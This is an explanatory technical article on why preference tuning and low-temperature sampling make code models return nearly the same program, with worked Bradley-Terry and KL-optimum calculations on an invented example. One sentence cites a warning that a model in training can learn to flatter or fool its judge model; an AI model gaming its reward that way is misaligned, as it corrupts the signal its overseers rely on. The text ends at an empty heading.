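# Why preference-tuned code models write nearly the same program at low temperature, and what that says about the reward

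## What does it mean that a code model keeps writing the same program?

A large language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) that could come next. A code model is a language model trained heavily on source code. To produce a program, a separate routine called the sampler picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the program ends. The probability of the whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model and a request together therefore define a distribution over complete programs, and each answer a user sees is one draw from it.

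A code model samples each answer, so the same request can produce different programs, but in practice it often produces nearly the same one. Someone who asks for a small function twenty times at a low temperature (a number that controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely tokens) may well get twenty near-copies that differ in a variable name or a comment. This is harmless if they want only one working function, but it becomes a problem when people draw many samples in the hope that one will pass, because a near-copy of a failed program will usually fail too. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, a benchmark of how many different algorithms code models produce, mention two other problems. Near-copies are less useful to engineers, who sometimes run several different implementations of one program so that a fault in one does not bring down the rest, and programmers who learn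 from model output see fewer ways of solving a problem.

### An invented example

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, so [4, 9, 9, 7] gives 7. Suppose also that a base model (a language model trained only to predict text) solves it in five ways. The shares below are made up and include only correct programs, sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities.

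| Approach | How it works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the set | Drop duplicates, sort, take the last but one | 0.40 |
| One pass | Go through the list once, keeping the two largest values so far in two variables | 0.25 |
| Heap | Put the distinct numbers in a heap, a structure with the largest item on top, and take off two | 0.15 |
| Remove the maximum | Delete every copy of the largest number, then take the largest of the rest | 0.12 |
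| Recursion | Call the function on ever shorter lists and merge the top two values | 0.08 |

Each share is the summed probability of many texts. The 0.40 for sorting covers every text that sorts the set, whatever its variable names, comments and layout, and any one of those texts may be improbable. But the choice between approaches can depend on very few tokens. Once the function body opens with `return sorted(`, the one-pass solution is very unlikely.

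Twenty draws from this distribution would contain eight sorts on average. The chance that all twenty would be sorts is 0.4 to the twentieth power, or about one in ninety million. So if a later version of the model returns the sort all twenty times, luck is not a plausible explanation. Either the model or the way its outputs are sampled has changed and raised the probability of a sort.

### From the base model to the released one

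Developers build a code model in stages, and any stage can change the shares. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document one family of models in unusual detail, and they released the data and intermediate versions along with the final models. They trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as code and mathematics, then on another 50 or 100 billion so that the models could handle longer texts. The resulting models continue whatever text they are given, so after the first line of a function they produce the kind of code that tends to follow such a line in their training data, including bad code.

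All training after that is called post-training, and a model that has been through it is a tuned model. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how post-training shifts the values that models express, describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as typically the first step. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. People write some of the answers, and other models write many. If nearly every answer to a question about lists uses a sort, the model will sort more often, even though nobody decided that sorting was better.

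Preference training usually comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same request. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Both methods commonly penalise the model for departing from its starting point, the reference model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that preference tuning gives a model "taste", and warns that the judge is often itself a model, which a language model can learn to flatter or fool.

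The last common ingredient is a test reward. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes the method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as training on a rule-based verifier instead of a learned preference model. For code, the verifier can run the program against tests, and a pass usually earns 1 and a failure 0. All five approaches in the invented example would earn 1, so the reward doesn't favor any of them, although training on it may still change how often the model writes each one. *What Broke & Why* points out that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. If the model never writes a recursive solution during training, it will never be rewarded for one.

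Current models combine these stages in different ways, and some skip one. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a code model that goes straight from SFT to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its developers preferred RLVR to RLHF because a program could check every training prompt, so they didn't need a learned reward model, whose noise might obscure the signal. They also dropped the penalty for departing from the SFT model. However, one of their graders is a language model that marks free-form answers, so a judge's preferences still have some influence on the reward.

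The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained using both preferences and test rewards. The Qwen team sampled several answers to each request from their strongest in-house models, had a judging model compare them in pairs on accuracy, usefulness and conversational style, and used the ranked results for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preferences therefore influenced the model through the choice of SFT examples. The team then trained separate expert models, one of them on rewards from unit tests, and distilled the experts back into the SFT model. If the test rewards narrowed the range of programs that expert wrote, distillation may have passed this narrowing on to the released model.

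Ettinger and colleagues describe both extremes within one model family. Olmo 3 Think goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, while Olmo 3 RL-Zero goes directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. Public descriptions of the large commercial models are less detailed. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists software code, synthetic text, and prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning among the training text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* documentation states that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Neither statement is enough to attribute a narrow set of programs to one training stage.

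People therefore often use "RLHF-tuned" for models tuned by any method, and this has misled readers before. An early post about the loss of variety in an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* later retracted the attribution because OpenAI had trained that model by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then reported more narrowing in that model than in an RLHF one, and some cases where RLHF models gave more varied output than base models. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any base models among them. Some of those models may have been through RLHF, in which case fine-tuning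 could have reproduced their lack of variety. Either way, the raters' opinions shaped text-davinci-002, because their scores determined which model outputs it was trained on.

### What counts as the same program

Two programs can be the same in text, in algorithm or in behaviour, and it is easy to slide from one claim to another.

Identical text is the strictest test of sameness and the simplest to check. `sorted(set(nums))[-2]` and `sorted(set(values))[-2]` fail it, although no programmer would call them different solutions. They share an algorithm, which is usually what people mean when they complain of getting the same program twenty times. Identical behaviour is a looser test still. All five approaches in the table return 7 for [4, 9, 9, 7], and a test suite made of such lists would give all five the same result. They might still differ on a list that no test includes, such as [5, 5].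 The one-line sort crashes on that list because there is no second item to take, while a one-pass version might return an empty value.

The criteria for sameness of algorithm are less clear than those for text or behaviour, because the answer depends on how finely one compares the programs. Jangra and Muresan label each program by its paradigm (the overall approach, such as simulation), its techniques and its data structures, from lists of 13, 64 and 22 entries. They count a difference in paradigm as strong, a difference only in technique as medium, and a difference only in data structure as weak. Under such a scheme, people could reasonably disagree about whether the heap solution in the example is a different algorithm from the sort or the same idea with a different data structure.

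Even in the benchmark's own data, the boundary between the same algorithm and a different one is not sharp. For each of 1,000 test problems, Jangra and Muresan picked two human solutions that similarity measures and language-model judges had marked as algorithmically distinct. When they then applied the labels, both solutions received identical labels in 80 of the 1,000 pairs. In a trial on 100 pairs, six commercial models were fairly consistent in separating similar programs from dissimilar ones, and Jangra and Muresan attributed the remaining disagreement to where each model drew the line. A count of "distinct algorithms" therefore depends on both the programs and the threshold chosen for calling them different.

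Variety of wording and variety of meaning can also move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models through their training stages on 15 tasks, most of them outside programming. Variety of wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell. A tuned code model could likewise rename its variables from sample to sample and still write the same sorting algorithm every time.

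### A narrow model or a narrow sampler

The twenty sorts could have come about in two ways. One is that training changed the model, so that it now gives sorting a probability of, say, 0.98, where the base model gave it 0.40. This loss of variety in the learned distribution itself is called mode collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* measures it as a large rise in the model's confidence together with a fall in the entropy of its outputs (how spread out their distribution is).

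In the other case, the model still has the shares in the table, and the sampler narrows the output. A low temperature increases the most likely token's lead, and so do rules that discard unlikely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the sampler takes the top token at every step, so even the base model would return the same program every time, although most of its learned probability is on approaches that never appear.

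A user looking at twenty near-copies cannot tell which of these has happened. The obvious check is to raise the temperature and see whether the other approaches come back. Raising it does make code more varied, but not by much. Jangra and Muresan tried three open models and measured the variety of their correct programs as an effective number, roughly how many distinct kinds of solution a set contains. Going from a temperature of 0.2 to 0.8 added about one to that number, and going on to 1.2 added about another half. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a wide-ranging note, claims that temperature is useless after preference tuning because the distribution looks the same at every setting, which seems too strong for code.

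It is cleaner to compare models under the same sampler. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 from every version of Olmo 3 they studied, including the base model, whose recommended temperature is 1.0. Because the sampler was the same, any difference between versions has to come from training. The size of that difference may still depend on the temperature, because a low temperature can widen a small gap in the learned probabilities.

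Both kinds of narrowing are easy to confuse with model collapse, which concerns models trained on the output of earlier models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Most involve rising error or the disappearance of rare kinds of data over successive rounds of training. One, the loss of whole clusters of the real data, is sometimes also called "mode collapse". A code model can write the same function twenty times without repeated training on model output, because one round of tuning or just a low temperature is enough.

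The two subjects overlap at SFT when the example answers come from another model. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, so much ChatGPT output now circulates online and in training sets that even models without RLHF imitate its narrowness. A model could inherit this narrowness directly from another model, without a long chain of generations, which is one more reason to be careful about attributing narrow samples to a model's own preference training.

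### Where the sameness could come from

In the invented example, the model could have written twenty sorts for several reasons. The sampler may have left out other approaches that the model still gives a fair probability. The SFT examples may have contained little except sorts. Raters comparing two correct programs may have picked the one that looked more familiar. The reward may also have favoured sorting for reasons the raters never had, since a reward model can exaggerate a slight preference and a test suite with a time limit can fail a correct but slow program.

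A fifth source of the sameness is the task. Sorting the set takes one short line in Python, and perhaps most programmers would write the same one. Karouzos and colleagues found that easier tasks with a dominant strategy lost the most variety. After SFT, the Think version of Olmo 3 kept 36% of the base model's variety on school-level word problems, where it was right 92% of the time, and 54% on geometry problems, where it was right half the time. Some of that variety was lost because the model gave fewer wrong answers, which is desirable. The shares in the table therefore count only programs that work.

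The sameness can come from the sampler, the examples, the raters, the reward or the task. These causes can also act together, and the sampler amplifies the effect of the others. Anyone who wants to infer the reward from the samples has to identify the cause first, because only the raters and the reward carry information about what the training favored.

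## How do repeated preference ratings concentrate probability on a few programs?

Even mild preferences among raters can turn a varied model into a narrow one. Suppose raters compare correct solutions to the second-largest-number task and prefer the sorting solution to each of the four alternatives in 60 out of 100 comparisons. A model that copied the raters' split would still write the other solutions fairly often. But the optimal model under the usual training objective, with a KL penalty strength of 0.1, writes the sorting solution about 97.5% of the time. The calculation first converts the votes into a reward, then converts the reward into new probabilities.

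### From votes to a reward

Developers usually convert votes into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every program y a reward r(y) and sets the chance that program a beats program b at

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, so only the gap between them matters. If program a wins a share q of the comparisons, the gap that reproduces this share is log(q / (1 − q)), where log is the natural logarithm. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 60–40 split gives 0.405, and a 90–10 split gives 2.197.

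The reward model outputs a score r(y) for each answer y, and developers adjust it to maximize the probability it assigns to the votes they collected. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the best fit is the true reward if the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited. Neither condition holds exactly, but the result is useful because any narrowing that remains after a perfect fit can't come from errors in the reward model.

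A 60–40 split could mean that every rater chooses the sort about 60% of the time, or that 60% of raters always choose it and 40% never do. The Bradley-Terry gap is the same either way. Split votes are also common. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained raters disagreed with one another in 37% of comparisons, and with the researchers in 23%.

### From the reward to the tuned model

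The second step trains the language model to earn a high average reward while paying a penalty for departing from the reference model. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − beta × KL(tuned, reference)

The KL term is the average, over programs drawn from the tuned model, of the logarithm of each program's tuned probability divided by its reference probability. It is zero when the two models assign every program the same probability, and it grows as the tuned model moves probability onto programs that the reference model rarely writes.

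Without the penalty, the best strategy is to write only the highest-scoring program. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with two answers that raters prefer 51% to 49%. The preferred answer has a slightly higher reward, so a model that maximises reward alone gives it every time.

With the penalty, the optimum follows from a balancing argument. At the best distribution, r(y) − beta × log(tuned(y) / ref(y)) must be the same for every program. If it were higher for the sort than for the heap, moving a little probability from the heap to the sort would improve the total. Solving for the tuned probabilities gives

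tuned(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing this formula for program a by the same formula for program b removes Z. Because exp(r(a) − r(b)) equals q / (1 − q), the odds between the two programs become

tuned(a) / tuned(b) = ref(a) / ref(b) × (q / (1 − q))^(1/beta)

Here the raters' odds in favor of the sort are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With beta at 0.1, the exponent is 10, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. The sort starts with a probability of 0.40, and its rivals have a combined 0.60. Multiplying the sort's 0.40 by that factor gives about 23.1, so its share becomes 23.1 / (23.1 + 0.60), or about 0.975. The formula strictly applies to single texts, but if raters like all versions of the sort equally, every version gets the same factor and the calculation works for the approach as a whole.

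The result depends on both numbers. This table gives the sort's ideal share when its share starts at 0.40 and it beats every other program by the same margin.

| Sort wins | beta = 1 | beta = 0.5 | beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of comparisons | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.975 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.9997 |

When programs that sort have a 0.975 share of the probability, twenty draws are all programs that sort about 60% of the time, compared with one time in ninety million before tuning. A mild preference and a weak penalty are therefore enough to explain the twenty near-copies, even without lowering the temperature.

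The penalty for leaving the reference model permits this because the reference model already writes the sort with probability 0.40. Putting all the probability on the sort gives a KL term of log(1/0.40), about 0.92. Multiplied by beta, that is a penalty of 0.09, which is less than the 0.24 rise in average reward. The penalty restrains rare programs more, but at this beta one can still take over, even if the base model wrote other programs more often. If raters preferred recursion 60–40 to every rival, its ideal share would go from 0.08 to 0.83.

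### What repetition does to the gap

Asking more people about the same pair makes the estimate of the gap more precise but does not widen the gap. If 6 raters out of 10 choose the sort, the estimated gap is 0.405, with a standard error of about 0.65. If 600 out of 1,000 do, the estimate is still 0.405, but the standard error falls to about 0.06.

That uncertainty matters more than it would in an opinion poll, because dividing by beta magnifies the error along with the estimate. With 100 ratings, the standard error is about 0.20. At a beta of 0.1, gaps one standard error below and above 0.405 multiply the odds by roughly 7 and 440. Even raters with no preference will split at least 55–45 in one direction or the other in more than a third of such samples, and a 55–45 split multiplies the odds by more than 7. So part of what looks like a learned preference may be chance in the ratings. More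 data would remove only that part. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) points out that the narrowing produced by the objective itself persists however much preference data developers collect.

If every rater chooses the sort, however, the Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap is best. The training loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at a gap of 5, and smaller still at 10. Training therefore keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. At a beta of 0.1, a gap of 5 already multiplies the odds of the sort by e to the fiftieth power.

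Unanimous ratings are not unusual, since a pair that one person rates once is unanimous by definition. The reward gap stays finite mostly because the reward model uses the same parameters for many pairs. If the sort wins on one list problem and loses on a similar one, a single large gap can't fit both votes. Developers can also limit the gap by ending the fitting early, as Xiao and colleagues did in their experiments to avoid over-optimising the reward model. Shared parameters also let raters' habits add up without repeated ratings of the same pair. A slight preference for one-line solutions across thousands of different tasks can teach the reward model to favour one-line solutions to tasks that nobody rated.

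Repeating preference tuning concentrates probability much more than collecting more votes does, provided that the tuned model becomes the new reference. Each round multiplies each program's probability by exp(r/beta), before normalization. The exponents add, so two rounds at a beta of 0.1 have the same ideal result as one round at 0.05. In the example, the second round raises the factor from 58 to about 3,300 and the sort's share from 0.975 to 0.9995. Even at a conservative beta of 1, ten rounds are equivalent to one round at 0.1. If the developers keep the original reference throughout, the effect does not accumulate, because every round has the same optimum.

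Later rounds also yield less information about the alternatives. If raters compare two programs drawn from the model after the first round, both will be sorts about 95% of the time. Those votes can refine how the reward compares one sort with another, say on variable names or comments, but they can't correct the reward gap between the sort and the heap.

### Why direct preference optimisation has the same optimum

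DPO skips the reward model, so it might seem to escape this arithmetic. It doesn't, because its designers obtained it by solving the same formula for the reward:

r(y) = beta × log(tuned(y) / ref(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when one program's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley-Terry model can then predict the chance that a beats b using only beta and the two models' probabilities. DPO adjusts the tuned model until those predictions fit the votes. To predict a 60–40 split, beta times the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change must equal 0.405. At a beta of 0.1, that factor is 58, as before.

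Skobelev and colleagues describe DPO as directly fitting a model that has the same form as the optimum of reward-based training. The two methods share this ideal result, but real runs can end elsewhere. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, many of which the model may not have written itself, whereas RLHF scores new answers that the model writes during training. Xiao and colleagues list this mismatch among the reasons other researchers have given for DPO's weaker results. Unanimous ratings are also harder to handle in DPO. They push for an ever larger gap between the preferred and rejected programs, and because there is no separate reward to inspect or cap, that pressure acts directly on the programs' probabilities.

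### When the optimum itself is narrow

Xiao and colleagues raise a different objection. They want a model's answers to match the raters' split, but reference probabilities enter the formula in the same way as votes. At a beta of 1, the formula reproduces the raters' 60–40 split only if the reference model gives both programs the same probability. In the example, the reference model gives the sort 0.40 and the one-pass solution 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.5, the odds from the 60–40 vote, gives about 71 to 29. The same vote for the sort over recursion gives 88 to 12.

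Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority view practically disappears. A small beta can cause it. With beta at 0.1, an answer that more than 70% of raters prefer ends up with a share above 99%. A lopsided reference model can also cause it, because a reward gap of ordinary size can't make up for a starting probability near zero. To see how common such lopsidedness is, they drew two responses to each prompt from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative preference between the two responses was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was much more even.

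The suspected cause is length. A text's probability tends to fall exponentially as the text grows, so two responses of different lengths can have very different probabilities. This limits what the finding implies for code, because a model can strongly prefer one particular text to another and still vary its algorithm. For example, the probabilities of a one-line sort and a commented ten-line loop may differ by many orders of magnitude, even when their approaches have shares of 0.40 and 0.25.

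The same experiments also give some idea of how far real training moves a model. When Xiao and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B with the standard penalty, lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 reduced the entropy of its outputs from 1.05 to 0.92 and raised the divergence from the reference model from 0.01 to 0.05. The direction agrees with the formula, but both changes are modest. These were small models trained on conversational preferences, so the figures don't transfer directly to code, but they suggest that a training run can stay far closer to its starting point than a calculation like the one above implies.

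Xiao and colleagues also caution that the learned reward may be on the wrong scale. Suppose the true gap between two programs is 0.405 but the reward model outputs 0.1. Dividing by a beta of 0.1 then multiplies the odds by 2.7 rather than 58. Here a small beta partly corrects the reward model's underestimate. A reward model that overstates the gap would cause the opposite error. The factor of 58 is therefore right only if the fitted rewards are on the raters' own scale, which can't be determined from beta alone.

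*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, ICLR 2026) makes the general argument most directly. Training with the KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, the optimum derived above. If that target has nearly all its probability on one program, a training algorithm that works perfectly will produce a collapsed model. Many researchers instead attribute narrow outputs to reverse KL, the version that averages over the model's own outputs, because it has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution and ignoring the others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this misplaces the problem, and they show that a target can be equally narrow when the penalty uses the other direction of KL or when an entropy bonus replaces it.

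*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) supports the claim that the target determines which behaviours survive training. It studies a simple mixture with two well-defined peaks, one for old behaviour and one for new. Training with reverse KL converged to the target and kept the old peak when the target included it. The setting involves no programs, and the model can represent both peaks exactly, so the result is only weak evidence about whether large models would do the same.

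When rewards differ, a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a beta of 0.001 leaves effectively one solution in the target. When rewards are equal, the exponential factors cancel and the odds stay where the reference model had them, so the sort and the one-pass solution would remain at 8 to 5 however small beta became. Equal rewards therefore yield a narrow target only if the reference model already concentrates probability on a few of the programs that earn them. Tests that score every working program as 1 create equal rewards, and Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) derive the same cancellation for that case in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*.

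*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it contains a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof uses the same formula, and the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, then so does the optimum, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential never gives zero. But that probability can be very small. After tuning at a beta of 0.1, recursion has a share of about 0.0034 in the example, so a user would have to draw about 300 programs to expect one that uses it. Twenty draws would include one only about 6.5% of the time, so a guarantee of nonzero probability is of little use to someone who draws twenty programs hoping to get different ones.

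The optimum may not describe the models that developers release. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that developers do not always use an explicit KL penalty and rarely train to convergence. They still consider the formula a reasonable approximation, since a model that starts at the reference and stops training early usually stays near it. Early stopping thus has part of the effect of a larger beta. On that reading, the formula gives the direction in which preference training moves a model, and the distance depends on details that developers often don't publish.

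### A preference for what is familiar

So far the example has assumed that raters lean toward the sort. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests why they might. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily read text as more truthful and better made. Raters who share these habits will favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and propose a prompting method to work around it.

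To put the idea into the formula, they need a measure of how conventional a text is. They use its log-probability under a base model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing what usually follows what. The reward then becomes

r(y) = true quality(y) + alpha × log ref(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a request and so cancels. Alpha is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives exp(alpha × log ref(y) / beta), which equals ref(y) to the power alpha/beta. Together with the factor of ref(y) already present, the result is

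tuned(y) is proportional to ref(y)^(1 + alpha/beta) × exp(true quality(y) / beta)

Programs of equal quality have the same last factor, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. Those depend only on the reference distribution raised to a power greater than one, which makes large shares larger and small ones smaller. This bias acts as a tie-breaker, and ties are common in code because many programs can be equally correct.

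If alpha is 0.2 and beta is 0.1, the power is 3. The last column below shows the example's shares cubed and rescaled to sum to one, next to the result of the plain 60–40 preference.

| Approach | Reference model | After a 60–40 preference for the sort | After typicality bias, alpha 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the set | 0.40 | 0.975 | 0.75 |
| One pass | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Heap | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
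| Remove the maximum | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Recursion | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

An alpha of 0.2 is a very slight bias. Raters choose the sort over the one-pass solution 52% of the time and over recursion 58% of the time, and a developer glancing through the votes would probably miss the difference. The two columns differ in shape because a preference for the sort alone reduces every rival by the same factor, whereas typicality bias leaves the second most common approach with a fair share and nearly removes the rest. If the sort has a share of 0.75, twenty draws would all be sorts only about once in 300 tries. At this strength, then, typicality bias would have to combine with the effects of the sampler or another stage of training to produce the twenty near-copies.

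Typicality bias also predicts which approaches gain probability, which the Bradley-Terry calculation alone does not. By itself, it can only strengthen approaches the base model already favoured, whereas a general preference can promote any approach, including a rare one like recursion.

Zhang and colleagues present this as a cause in the data, whereas earlier work blamed the algorithm, and argue that it would persist even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. That is correct, but the size of the effect depends on beta as well as on the raters. With the same alpha of 0.2 and a beta of 1, the power is 1.2 and the sort's probability rises only from 0.40 to 0.44. The bias in the ratings determines which programs gain probability, and the weak penalty causes most of the amplification, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

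The table applies the power to whole approaches, but the formula applies it to the probability of each individual text, and an approach is a collection of texts. Suppose the sort's 0.40 consists of four texts with a probability of 0.10 each, while the one-pass solution's 0.25 is spread over 25 texts at 0.01 each. Cubing each text's probability and adding up the results for each approach gives the sort an advantage of 160 to 1, compared with about 4 to 1 in the table. Approaches that programmers can write in only a few natural ways would therefore gain probability from those with many equivalent versions. A one-line sort leaves little room for variation, so it might gain even more than the table shows.

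The simple power form also requires the reference model to be the measure of typicality. In most pipelines the reference is a model after supervised fine-tuning, while what raters find familiar presumably resembles the base model's broader training data. The optimum is then the fine-tuned model's probability multiplied by a power of the base model's. If fine-tuning had taught the model to prefer heaps, typicality bias could pull it partly back toward sorts.

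### The evidence for typicality bias

Raters may choose typical answers because those answers are better, rather than because they are typical. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses in which both answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then computed each response's log-probability under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to test whether the more probable response in a pair was also rated more helpful.

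The estimates of alpha were 0.57 with the Llama model and 0.65 with the GLM model, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the effect is larger than chance would explain. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave somewhat lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49. Because the results are similar for two base models from different developers, they are unlikely to depend on one model's quirks.

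Matching answers on correctness does not control for other qualities. A conventional answer may be clearer or better organised, and a rater who finds it more helpful for that reason is not objectionably biased. With code, familiarity to the reader is arguably part of the quality, since someone has to maintain the program. The fit shows that typicality predicts helpfulness ratings among answers rated equally correct, but it is harder to tell from these ratings whether raters reward typicality itself.

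These values of alpha are larger than the 0.2 in the example, but they can't replace it directly because Zhang and colleagues estimated alpha from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a program of 100 tokens, the log-probability of the whole answer is 100 times the average, so an alpha of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the whole. With beta at 0.1, the power would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7.

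Even a power of 1.06 can matter, because whole texts differ so much in log-probability. The fitted odds are easier to interpret. A response one standard deviation more typical than another had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being the more helpful one. A beta of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, which multiplies the ideal odds in favor of the more typical response by 33 to 47. Two correct programs for the same small task probably differ by less than a standard deviation in typicality, so the factor would probably be smaller for them.

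Zhang and colleagues then looked for the pattern in four more preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five smaller base models. The base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, against 50% by chance. This is much weaker evidence than the HelpSteer result, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings to distinguish typicality from quality. GPT-4 labeled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, which suggests that a model acting as judge, as in Qwen3-Coder-Next's training, can favor typical responses as human raters do.

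None of these estimates is for code alone, where the bias could be weaker or stronger. A rater can run two programs and see that both work, which might leave less room for a vague impression of quality. But once both programs pass, familiarity may be one of the few things left to choose by, and a reviewer who has read many sorting functions will check another one faster than an unusual recursion. To measure the bias directly, researchers would need pairs of programs that pass the same tests, votes from people who knew that both passed, and each program's probability under a base model. The programs in each pair would also need to be similar in length and clarity, or the estimate would again mix a preference for familiar code with a reasonable preference for readable code.

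## Why do temperature, top-k and top-p then return the same program?

In the second-largest-number example, the model tuned with typicality bias would rarely write twenty sorting programs in a row at its unmodified probabilities, but at a temperature of 0.2 it does so about 98 times in 100. The lower temperature causes this difference, and it makes an untuned model look fairly uniform too.

### What each rule does

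At every step the model gives each token i a raw score z(i), and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z(i)). Temperature, written T, divides the scores before that conversion:

p_T(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / (sum of exp(z(j) / T) over all tokens j)

Since exp(z/T) is exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, the rule can also work directly on probabilities, which is how Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, write it:

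p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / (sum of p(j)^(1/T) over all tokens j)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.2 raises each one to the fifth power, which widens the most likely token's advantage, and a temperature of 2 takes square roots, which narrows it. Dividing by a temperature of 0 is impossible, so at that setting the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

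Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales what is left so that it sums to one:

p_k(i) = p(i) / (total probability of the k likeliest tokens) if i is among them, otherwise 0

*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that top-k and top-p discard unlikely tokens because a language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, including absurd ones. Each absurd token is very unlikely, but there are so many that a long text would probably include one without the cutoff, and it can derail everything after it.

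*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales them in the same way. Unlike in top-k, the number of tokens kept can vary from step to step.

Samplers commonly apply temperature, then top-k, then top-p, and then draw a token. Some software applies temperature last, and the order can affect which tokens remain after filtering.

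### The example at a temperature of 0.2

We assume for now that a single token determines the program's approach, so the shares in the example are the probabilities of the options for that token. Here, "the tuned model" means the one with typicality bias.

| Approach | Base, T = 1 | Base, T = 0.2 | Tuned, T = 1 | Tuned, T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the set | 0.40 | 0.905 | 0.75 | 0.9991 |
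| One pass | 0.25 | 0.086 | 0.18 | 0.0009 |
| Heap | 0.15 | 0.007 | 0.04 | below 0.0001 |
| Remove the maximum | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |
| Recursion | 0.08 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 |
| Chance that ten draws are all sorts | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The base model was trained without preference ratings, but at T = 0.2 it still writes ten sorts in a row more than a third of the time.

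Top-p removes most of the remaining difference between the models. With p at 0.95, applied after temperature, the base model keeps two approaches, because the sort has a probability of only 0.905 and adding the one-pass solution takes the total past the threshold. The tuned model keeps only the sort. With p at 0.90, both models keep only the sort, so sampling could not distinguish them. If the software applied top-p before temperature, a threshold of 0.90 would keep four of the base model's approaches, and the one-pass solution would still appear in about 9 of 100 draws.

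So agreement at a low temperature is poor evidence that training narrowed the model. Ten sorts are only 2.7 times as likely from the tuned model as from the base model at T = 0.2, but more than 500 times as likely at T = 1. Sampling at T = 1 with no truncation is a better test of whether a model is narrow, even for people who would never use those settings for real work.

### How the sampler compounds the training

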